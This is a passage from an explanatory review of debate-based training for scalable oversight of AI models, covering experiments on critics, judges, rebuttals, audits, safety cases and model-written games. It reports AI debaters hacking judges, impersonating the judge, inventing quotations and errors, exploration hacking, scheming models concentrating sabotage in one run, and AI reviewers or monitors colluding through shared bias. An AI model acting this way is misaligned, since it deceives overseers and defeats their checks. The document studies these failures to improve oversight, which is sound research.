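Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. A word limit may protect the judge from bad arguments, but it can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They suggest looking for other protocols, stronger judges or better judge instructions that would make longer critiques safe.

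Restricting the proposer's writing was less successful. In another version of judge-only training, the proposer had to present its solution in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check. The proposer's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without the rule. The researchers suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

### What the payoffs taught the critic

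The standard prompt instructed DeepMind's critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions and criticised only errors that changed the answer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. By then it behaved the same as a critic prompted to make the strongest possible case against every solution.

The payoff explains this change. The proposer earns r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic earns 1 − r. Suppose that when the critic confirms a correct solution, seven of eight verdicts favour the proposer, so the critic earns 0.125. If the critic instead complains about the wording and changes two of those seven verdicts, it earns 0.375, so training makes such complaints more common. A designer who wants an honest critic therefore has to choose a payoff that rewards honesty, as well as instructing the critic to be honest.

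Training on the payoff also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. One experiment used a proposer prompted to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and reach a false conclusion. At first it complied, sometimes so clumsily that it revealed its instructions. With training it learned to ignore them and solve the problems normally, and its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a proposer with the standard prompt. Solving a problem correctly was apparently an easier way to win than defending an error. This is a fairly mild test, because a bad instruction in a prompt may be much easier to train away than bad behaviour that earlier training has reinforced.

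A critic instructed to mislead did not improve in the same way. Facing a weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. This lowered the judge's MCC, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

Kenton and colleagues argue that a critic may lie without defeating the purpose of the debate, because after training the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the best available case regardless of the truth. They admit that their critic fell short of this ideal, because it often resorted to bold text, capital letters and claims of a catastrophic flaw. Since one model plays both roles, the critic's bluffing could also spread to the answers that people use. The researchers leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

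#### Other ways to pay the players

The obvious remedy is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the proposer and using the true answers to train the critic. When the critic was rewarded for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When it was rewarded for leading the frozen judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The model could therefore learn to recognise errors but had difficulty convincing the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too unlikely to change its first verdict. Rewarding the critic for right verdicts also requires true answers, so a developer could do it only on problems that already have them.

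Allowing draws did not help. In preliminary experiments, debates that could end in a draw did no better than judge-only training, and sometimes worse.

Competition without criticism did not help either. The researchers showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. Reward hacking came sooner than when the judge scored one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. A rival solution apparently does not protect against reward hacking as an opponent who points out faults can.

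The question the judge has to answer also affects what the critic can achieve. DeepMind's judge ruled only on the final answer, so the critic could find a real flaw in the reasoning and still deserve to lose if the answer was correct. The judge might then have to solve the whole problem to be sure of its verdict, which would remove some of the benefit of narrowing a dispute to one small step.

### Who has the last word

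The critic speaks last in DeepMind's two-turn debate. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic also spoke last and exploited this more openly. In that experiment, copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model, argued about competition mathematics before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. One version had a proposal and a critique, and another added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final statement by the critic.

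The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, general terms, for example by repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn version, it also learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct and then attack it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer respond. After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions.

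The proposer nevertheless became more accurate throughout training. With the weak judge, its accuracy was between the results of judge-only training and training on true answers. (With a judge as capable as the debaters, all the procedures did about equally well.)

Training can favour correct solutions even when the judge rejects most of them. Suppose that harsh critiques lower the judge's acceptance rate from 80% to 15% for correct solutions and from 30% to 5% for wrong ones. The average reward advantage of a correct solution then falls from 0.50 to 0.10. It disappears only if the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often, as happens when the critic wins every time. DeepMind's runs without word limits came close to this. Wells and colleagues capped each turn at 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words, which may have kept their critic from becoming as dominant.

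They ran each procedure only once, so the accuracy gains are tentative. DeepMind's researchers add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by shortening its reasoning. The judge hacking is easier to interpret, because it appeared with both judges and follows from the rules, under which the critic always gained by persuading the judge to reject a solution and nobody could answer its last claim. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides make their final statements simultaneously, as in Arnesen's debates, or penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious.

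#### Adding a rebuttal

A rebuttal gives the proposer the last word instead. Adding one made no difference in DeepMind's preliminary tests with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already reliable. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem alone.

With this judge, the debate with a rebuttal worked best, followed by the two-turn debate and then judge-only training. The rebuttal brought the proposer's accuracy nearly back to the level it had reached in two-turn debates with the standard judge. The MCC started lower than in those debates but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the proposer's final accuracy may depend more on how quickly a judge deteriorates than on how good it is at the start.

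The arguments did not become more honest. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer's rebuttals also used capital letters and accusations. Still, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details than it had in two-turn debates. In one debate, the critic vaguely told the judge to examine a correct calculation. The proposer explained the calculation again, and the judge accepted the solution.

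The rebuttal gives the judge more information and also means the critic no longer speaks last, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Comparing the results with those of the four-turn debate, in which the critic speaks last again, would help separate the two effects.

Rebuttals may be less useful when nobody is training the debaters. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals left the quality of the judge's verdicts essentially unchanged. Rebuttals may still help in training, the post adds, which those experiments did not test.

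### Whether the critic has to learn

Training usually changes the proposer and the critic together, so it is hard to tell whether the critic's improvement matters. Gould and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment studied this without training either player. They used best-of-N selection, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest payoff. Selecting from more responses imitates a more heavily trained player.

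Their method works as follows:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a question.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
3. The judge reads each solution with each critique and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
4. To imitate a better critic, the method gives more weight to the critiques that produce the lowest probabilities.
5. To imitate a better proposer, it gives more weight to the solutions that keep the highest probabilities after those critiques.

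The researchers can calculate the effect of different amounts of selection from the same collection of responses. If N solutions stand in order from worst to best by the judge's score, and the proposer draws n of them at random with replacement, the chance that it keeps the solution in position k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the chance of keeping the highest-scoring one is 2% for one draw and 18% for ten. The method can strengthen each player separately, which ordinary self-play cannot do. However, with 20 rebuttals to every critique, each question required more than 50,000 responses and cost about $500.

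#### What best-of-N selection found

Most of the results come from debates between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged by a weaker open model. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles about coloured grids, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. On the programming problems, when the proposer faced only the judge, stronger selection made it win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic removed this effect and also improved accuracy on the proofs.

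Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think, without any debate, worked less well than debate on the programming problems and puzzles but better on the proofs.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy compared with using a critic that simply followed its prompt. The invented scores below show how this can happen.

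| Solution | Judge alone | After three different critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the proposer scores best by choosing the wrong solution. With an ordinary critic, the average score already favours the correct one. The strongest critic widens the difference but leads to the same choice. Similarly, a follow-up analysis of the real data found that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped considerably, while looking for the most damaging critique added little. The main exception was the programming problems with rebuttals.

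Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually because they could find an input on which the program failed. One such critique reduced the judge's confidence in a wrong program from 59% to zero. The program gave 6 for that input, and the critic said the answer should be 4. The correct answer is 5, so the critic was right that the program failed but made an arithmetic mistake. On another problem, even the selected critics couldn't find a failing input, and selecting among them made the proposer less accurate.

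#### Why DeepMind's result may differ

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic along with the proposer. In their preliminary experiments, debates against a frozen critic did no better than judge-only training.

The amount of optimisation is one likely reason for the disagreement. Best-of-N selection can only choose among solutions that the original model already writes, and it treats each question separately. With reinforcement learning, a model can come to use a trick on every question that it rarely used at first, as happened when the proposer learned to impersonate the judge. When DeepMind's researchers trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at satisfying the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills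 are more specific. A frozen critic may have similar weaknesses that a proposer can discover over a long training run. This would fit the results from safety training, where defenders became less robust when their attackers stopped learning.

The critics also differed at the start. Arcadia Alignment used a capable model as critic and forbade it to concede, so it attacked every solution from the beginning. DeepMind's critic often conceded at first and became adversarial only through training. A critic that is already strong and adversarial has less to gain from training. Even DeepMind's critic seems to have stopped improving after a quarter of the run, so fairly short training might provide most of the benefit.

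Neither study settles the question. DeepMind's tests with frozen critics were preliminary, and their critic may have been weaker than Arcadia's. Arcadia's estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit from a better critic. Its debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often listed several nonexistent errors before reaching a real one, and by then the judge might no longer believe them. The judge also had to answer in a single word, although letting it reason first made little difference on the programming problems.

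A direct test would use reinforcement learning to train the same proposer twice, once against a frozen critic and once against a critic that also learns, with the same judge and word limit. Arcadia plans to compare its method with full training runs. In the meantime, a developer could reasonably start with a prompted critic but would need to watch for signs that the proposer has learned what that critic overlooks.

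## Testing whether the rules serve the developer's aim

A developer can tell that a proposer is exploiting its critic or judge only by measuring something other than the payoff. The experiments described so far suggest this procedure:

1. Write down the aim as a quantity that doesn't depend on who wins, such as the share of programs that work.
2. Set aside problems with known answers and keep them out of training.
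3. Choose baselines, such as the judge reading the answer alone, and allow them as much computation as the contest.
4. Before training, check that the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.
5. During training, compare win rates with accuracy.
6. Read transcripts, especially of debates that the judge got wrong.
7. Change one rule and repeat the test.

### An invented audit of 1,000 answers

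Suppose a developer tests a proposer on 1,000 problems early in training and again later.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 650 |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 630 | 640 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 90 of 300 | 280 of 350 |
| Proposer's win rate | 72% | 92% |
| Proposer's accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 71% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.32 |

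As training proceeds, the judge's acceptance rate rises from 90% to 98% for correct answers and from 30% to 80% for wrong ones. A correct answer's advantage therefore shrinks from 60 percentage points to 18, and the payoff favours correct answers much less. A developer who looked only at the win rate, or tested the judge only on correct answers, would see signs that training was going well.

The audit has to be fairly large, because with only 100 answers each time, a five-point fall in accuracy could easily be chance. The jump in accepted wrong answers would be obvious even in a sample that small, so it is the better early warning.

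Win rates in self-play should be interpreted carefully because they can stay level while both players change. Arnesen and colleagues measured a debater's skill by its win rate against other versions of itself from the same training run, then compared this win rate with the judge's accuracy.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* follows much of this procedure with debaters not trained on the judge's verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The proposer wrote its own answer, and a critic using the same model chose whether to agree. After two rounds of simultaneous speeches, a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy comparison, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. This is a fairer baseline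 than the usual one because the proposer never had to defend an answer chosen by the experimenters.

The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. The F1 score for correct answers is twice the number of correct answers the judge accepts, divided by the sum of the number of answers it accepts and the total number of correct answers. The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way, using rejections. In the invented audit, macro-F1 falls from 0.81 to 0.57.

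The last two columns below show how often the judge did its own checking, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
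| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the top three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between successful and unsuccessful pairs by comparing the critic with a judge that has read only the answer. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than that judge at classifying answers as right or wrong, and judges who heard from the critic scored within three points of it. In the other two pairs, the critic had almost no advantage. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so testing for that difference, though more obvious, would not have predicted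 which pairs succeeded. The judge also has to check what the critic tells it, and in the two unsuccessful pairs the judges did less checking when a critic was present.

A developer can test both conditions on a small labelled sample before training. The critic's opening message is enough, since later rebuttals added little. For the Opus pair, the opening message cost $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for a full debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment also can't show which matters more.

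#### Choosing the baselines

Debates with the larger Qwen pair used about 60,000 tokens per problem and consultancy used 38,000, so the extra computation might have explained the gain. The researchers checked this by adding a second, independent consultant. This made no significant difference to the larger pair's score and reduced the smaller pair's from 0.694 to 0.638. They did not run this check on the puzzles.

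The follow-up post *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics problems, for which the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. With the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when it read only the answer. Debate therefore avoided the harm of one-sided advocacy but did not improve on having no advocacy. With the larger Qwen pair, debate scored higher (0.690) than both consultancy (0.535) and the answer alone (0.641).

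A gullible judge can also make consultancy look worse than it is. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an earlier experiment in which the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The speaker's group responded by training a better-calibrated judge.

Another useful baseline is the same judge's opinion before the debate, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Comparing judges' opinions before and after shows how many the debate corrected and how many it misled, since both numbers can be large even when average accuracy barely changes.

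### Reading transcripts and repeating the test

Transcripts can show why a judge got better or worse. In one programming debate, the larger Qwen critic argued that a program accepted impossibly small totals. The judge worked through a new test case and found that the program failed it. Without the critic, the judge had rechecked the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program.

A gpt-oss judge dismissed an equally useful criticism of a program that printed 4 when its input was 0, although it should have printed 1. The critic identified this input but got the program's output wrong. The judge wrongly replied that the program treated zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

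Claude Opus did the reviewing, and no person checked its ratings. Large differences, such as the drop in the gpt-oss judge's checking from 82% to 31%, are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

The transcripts also led the researchers to suspect their instructions to the judge. They had told it to be sceptical and to construct its own checks, and it sometimes invented a bug in a correct program that both debaters had approved. They reran the judge with simpler instructions, with a larger model, and with both.

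| Judge for the larger Qwen debaters | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B model, original instructions | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| 35B model, simpler instructions | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| 122B model, original instructions | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| 122B model, simpler instructions | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

Debate's score hardly changed, while consultancy's rose. About half of debate's original advantage therefore came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse at assessing one-sided arguments. With both changes, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant. Simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, though, partly because it began to produce verdicts in an unreadable format.

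#### Errors in the answer key

The labels may be wrong. In an AI-assisted review of BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found at least one problem in 646 of them. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine.

Such errors can be especially harmful in a debate, because a critic can truthfully predict that a good program will fail the test. In an earlier experiment on the uncorrected tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% after reading the answer alone. The researchers traced the difference to faulty specifications and tests. A developer should therefore check the answer key wherever capable debaters disagree with it.

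### Was it a debate, and was the score fair?

One commenter on the post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that a critic free to agree with the proposer is not an adversary. The commenter thought the set-up looked more like a complicated form of grading, and said that research on scalable oversight needs to test opponents who are trying to win. The researchers agreed that their debate was not adversarial. They proposed training models with payoffs that reward and penalise the debaters when they disagree, give nothing when both are right, and penalise both when they agree on a wrong answer.

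This objection limits what the test before training can predict. A critic may classify answers well when it is free to agree, but learn to attack every answer once its payoff depends on defeating the proposer, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did. A developer who plans to use opposing payoffs should repeat the test with a critic that always attacks, and run it again during training.

The commenter also argued that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in similar numbers. If half of the answers are correct and two judges guess at random, the one who accepts half of the answers scores 0.50, while the one who accepts 90% scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept answers, so it could score worse for this reason alone.

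The researchers calculated that, for the larger Qwen pair on programming problems, this effect would account for only about 0.01 of the 0.14 difference. They also used Youden's J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, which is zero for any random guesser. Debate's advantage remained significant in the pairs where they had originally found it. Plain accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus. The main result therefore holds despite the criticism of the score, though the criticism of the set-up still stands.

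Youden's J is also convenient to track in training because, when the proposer earns 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, it equals how much more a correct answer earns on average than an incorrect one. In the invented audit, J falls from 0.60 to 0.18.

### Which outcome should count

The most important measure depends on what the developer will use. The judge's accuracy matters most if people will rely on its verdicts, for example to decide which programs to install, but the proposer's accuracy matters more if the contest exists only to train the proposer. The two can move in opposite directions, as in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, where the proposer improved while the judge got worse.

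A judge can also be accurate without supervising the AI. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* describes a hypothetical judge that believes whatever answer an AI chooses to argue for. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right just as often, even though the AI would earn the same reward for lying.

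The benchmark therefore measures how much better an AI scores when it argues for the truth:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the AI's answer when the AI argues for the true answer, and p(false) is the probability when it argues for a false one. The credulous judge scores zero. If we use the acceptance rates in the invented audit as these probabilities, the difference falls from 1.10 to 0.21. In a small experiment with 100 questions, debate scored highest, and consultancy scored below a judge who ignored the AI's arguments. The measure depends on models lying convincingly when told to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might use different methods.

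Measuring the proposer's accuracy can also miss faulty reasoning, because most experiments score only the final answer. In a pilot mathematics debate run by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer reached the right number by assuming that the best sequence decreases by equal amounts. The critic accepted this crucial claim without checking it. If people will rely on the reasoning, the developer has to score its steps as well.

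Honesty in every turn is the strictest standard. A developer could measure it by sampling statements from each role and checking how many are false. This check would have caught the invented quotations that Kenton and colleagues' critic presented to a weakened judge, which measuring the proposer's accuracy did not reveal. Honesty in every turn matters most when the same model will later advise people, or when people will read the critiques themselves.

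A developer who plans to release only the proposer could reasonably make the proposer's accuracy the main measure, and pause training if the Matthews correlation falls or false statements become more common.

### A safety case built on debate

An audit needs problems with known answers, but developers most need scalable oversight for problems whose answers are unknown. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch would have to cover those problems too. In their scenario, one copy of a model advises researchers inside an AI company but cannot run code. Another works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing research that would take people one or two weeks, and returns a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

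| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has come close to an equilibrium | Proof that efficient debaters can reach one; rewards that have levelled off; evidence that the model isn't avoiding better strategies | Training settles on a poor strategy, or the model steers it there |
| Wrong answers are rare at that equilibrium | Proof that debate matches a full examination of the arguments; trials of human judges | Obfuscated arguments, shifting definitions or systematic human errors |
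| Errors stay rare in use | Evidence that retraining is frequent and reaches every copy | The model's behaviour changes between updates |
| The remaining errors are tolerable | An estimate of how many bad actions serious harm would require | The model becomes more capable, or separate runs coordinate |

For the second claim, the developers can't check every answer directly, so they would imagine a process, too large to run, that asks a judge about every possible argument and counterargument. They would need to show that this process is nearly always right, and that debate gives nearly the same results even though it follows only one line of argument. An audit on labelled problems shows how often judges make mistakes, which supports only part of the claim.

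#### When the model avoids better behaviour

The first claim has the largest gap because of exploration hacking, in which a debater deliberately avoids a good strategy. Its payoff may then level off as if it had nothing left to learn. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) produced this behaviour in specially built test models and found that monitoring could detect simple forms of it.

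Buhl and colleagues want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to take many attempts from a trusted model and keep the best. If the best attempts earn a reward of 0.80 where the trained debater earns 0.70, the debater has either failed to find a better strategy or avoided it. Another idea is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Nobody yet knows how to make such evidence robust. The approach would spare developers from having to define or detect scheming, because they would only need to look for missed reward. It is useful only if the reward is sound, because more exploration against a bad judge can uncover more ways to fool it.

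#### Why the argument allows for some errors

Even successful debate training would leave a small error rate, so the safety case covers only what Buhl and colleagues call low-stakes settings. If one decision can do at most ρ damage, and developers retrain the model after every k decisions, then ρ × k must be small compared with everything at stake. Debates continue during use to assess each answer and action, and the model keeps learning from the results. The finished paper must pass a stricter check of several debates in a row.

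Suppose sabotaging a paper takes at least 20 bad actions, and the agent takes 500 actions per run with an error rate of 1%. It would average five bad actions per run, and if the errors were independent, the chance of reaching 20 would be less than one in a million. But a scheming model could save its errors for a single run. Over 100 runs, the same average allows 500 bad actions, enough to fill that run. The developers therefore need retraining that responds within a run, as well as a good long-term average.

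If a single action could cause a disaster, retraining would come too late, and the third and fourth claims would both fail. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the model propose many candidate actions and applying debate to them before it carries one out, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem.

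## Where the comparison with games fails for open-ended work

Five features make chess safe to train on, and open-ended work, such as research or running a business, has none of them in full. The research agent in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, for example, works for 12 hours on a problem whose answer nobody knows.

| Feature | Chess | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | A program can list them all | An AI can write or do almost anything |
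| Winning | The rules settle it exactly | A fallible judge settles it |
| Interests | One side's gain is the other's loss | Both sides may gain by agreeing |
| Learning | Self-play reaches superhuman strength | Training may stall, with no reliable score to show it |
| Use | Matches follow the training rules | New tasks, often with no opponent or judge |

### Moves that nobody listed

A chess program can only move pieces, but a debater writes text, which can flatter a judge, threaten it or imitate its voice. When DeepMind's proposer wrote approving comments in the judge's name, it broke no rules, because nobody had thought to forbid this. An agent that can run code has even more options, such as editing the tests that score its work.

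Defenders of debate expect the opponent to expose bad moves, so the designer doesn't have to list every move and only has to deal with tricks an opponent can't answer. DeepMind's results partly support this, because the critic stopped the impersonation but then needed a word limit itself.

A developer can instead look for tasks with complete rules. People write such games slowly, so two recent projects had language models write them.

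### Games written by models

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets models design only part of each game. Fixed code assigns the payoffs, which always add up to zero, and controls what each player can see. One model describes a new game in words, and another writes the functions that determine which moves are legal, what they do and who has won.

A program can run without errors and still implement a different game from the one described. A model from a different family therefore writes the game again from the description alone, and the researchers play both versions with the same random seeds. If any result differs, they discard the game. They also discard games that never end, leak hidden information or duplicate an earlier game.

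As in *SPIRAL*, training compares each result with the result expected for a player on that side. There are hundreds of variants, and each has too few results for a reliable average, so Li's team combines a game's latest results with a prediction based on its rules, its size and the player's side.

The process started from *SPIRAL*'s three games and produced 26 more, with 336 variants in all. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%, so most of the improvement came from imitation. The same amount of imitation training gave 60.6% with the three original games and 60.8% with ordinary reasoning problems, so the new games added about two percentage points. Variety seems to explain some of this gain. With the number of recorded games held fixed, the average rose from 59.1%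 with 4 families of games to 63.5% with 23.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, gave the model more control. A single model writes a complete one-player task as a program, including the scoring, and then tries to solve it. If the task-writer earned points for the solver's failures, it could write impossible tasks. If it earned points for the solver's successes, it could write trivial ones. Liu's team therefore has it write a hint as well, and rewards it for how much the hint helps:

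hint payoff = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one task about audio settings, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. Impossible and trivial tasks both give a difference near zero.

The hint must not reveal the answer, but a puzzle that withholds a crucial fact and puts it in the hint could still produce a large difference. This is less attractive to the task-writer because the hint payoff has a weight of 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 rewards tasks that the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

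This raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight tests from 50.2% to 58.3%, compared with 53.0% for a fixed set of human-designed tasks. In one control, the researchers stopped training the task-writer and removed its memory of earlier tasks, and the average fell to 40.5%, well below the untrained model's. In another, they removed the web pages and textbooks that the task-writer used as source material, and it wrote the same maze task 41 times in a row.

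Both projects give developers more games to train on, but they can use only tasks that a program can score, and they don't provide a way to score a research project. SPADE's checks on its reasoning games show only that a task runs, so a task with a mistaken scoring rule could pass them.

### Verdicts that can be wrong

When no program can determine the winner, a judge has to decide. Defenders of debate argue that the judge needs to settle only one small claim, but the judge's errors can do extra damage while the debaters are still learning.

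Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study this with a mathematical model. In each round, a proposer answers a question, debaters exchange arguments, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge, and they never see the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers the proposer gives.

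In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and there are 40 possible arguments. If the answer is no, the judge always says no. If the answer is yes, exactly one argument convinces the judge, and the debaters have to find it. They can try two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they make 10 mistakes and none afterwards.

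Now suppose the judge may wrongly reject the convincing argument up to five times. To be sure of the answer, the debaters must try every argument six times. This takes 120 rounds, in which they make 60 mistakes, so five errors by the judge cause 50 additional errors by the proposer.

Lechner and colleagues prove that this can happen generally. For any number d, there is a problem that debaters can learn with d mistakes when the judge is perfect, but that takes them a number of mistakes proportional to kd when the judge makes k errors. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the answer after each round, k wrong answers add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term, rather than multiplying the total.

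Another of their examples shows how errors can make learning impossible. All the questions have the same answer, yes or no, but the debaters don't know which. For each question, one of the four possible combinations of arguments leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Debaters who argue at random therefore get the right verdict three quarters of the time. If they always give the answer that has won most often so far, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the contest lasts.

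Suppose the judge also gets a random third of the questions wrong whatever the debaters say. The right answer then wins 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the time, so the verdicts contain no information, and the proposer will always get half of its answers wrong.

These are worst cases. In the example with 40 arguments, every error falls on the one argument that matters, whereas a real judge's errors would probably be more scattered. But training pushes debaters toward arguments that exploit a judge's errors, so a designer can't assume the errors will fall where they do little harm.

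Evidence from open-ended work itself is scarce. In a November 2026 test, debate gave little or no gain in checking research.

### Players who do better by agreeing

In chess, neither player can gain by helping the other, but AI systems that check each other's work may have a reason to go easy on each other, even if they never planned to.

*PROVE* (2026) examines agents that decide whether to accept a peer's work. If the reward depends only on whether the decision is right, an agent whose peer is right more than half the time earns more on average by accepting work without evidence than by rejecting it. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an incorrect one, and its peer is right 90% of the time. Accepting everything earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.1 for rejecting everything.

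The developer could add a penalty for accepting bad work. In this example, accepting everything would still earn more reward unless the penalty exceeded 8. If the peer were right 99% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 98. A more reliable peer requires a larger penalty, although the reviewer's duty to ask for evidence hasn't changed. In *PROVE*'s own experiment, the penalty would have had to exceed about 11. As a remedy, *PROVE* proposes rewarding agents for following the procedure, so that rejecting work that lacks evidence is the best choice however reliable the peer is.

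*PROVE* found that reflecting on feedback caused agents to drift toward accepting things without support. This mostly happened late in a long series of decisions, so a short test could miss it.

#### When a penalty for disagreement fails

Tying the agents' rewards together helps only under some conditions. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes two agents that each choose a number. The human wants both to choose the true value, but each agent has a bias toward a number above or below it. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between its choice and the number it prefers.

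Suppose the true value is 10 and the human also penalises each agent by 4.5 times the square of the difference between the two choices.

| Biases | Choices without the penalty | Choices with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 12 and 8 | 10.2 and 9.8 |
| +2 and +2 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |

The penalty pulls both agents close to the truth when their biases are opposite, but agents with the same bias already agree on a wrong number, so they incur no penalty. Bergemann and colleagues give a more general formula for opposite biases of unequal size, but the human has to know how one agent's bias determines the other's. Two copies of one model are more likely to have the same bias than opposite ones.

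A monitor can have the same problem. In another of the paper's examples, a strong AI (the actor) sees the true value, between 0 and 1, and chooses a number. A weaker AI (the monitor) doesn't see the value but knows the actor's bias. The human can choose how much power to give the monitor. The table shows the average squared error of the final choice, calculated with the paper's formulas for a monitor with a bias of 0.1.

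| Monitor's power | Unbiased actor | Actor with the monitor's bias | Actor with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the actor or impose a default | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Limit the range of permitted choices | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| Set the actor's reward | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets the reward steers the actor toward the number the monitor prefers. This corrects most of a large bias in the actor, but it also makes an unbiased actor biased. When both have the same bias, the monitor has no reason to interfere, whatever its powers, so they reach the result they would have agreed on without making any agreement.

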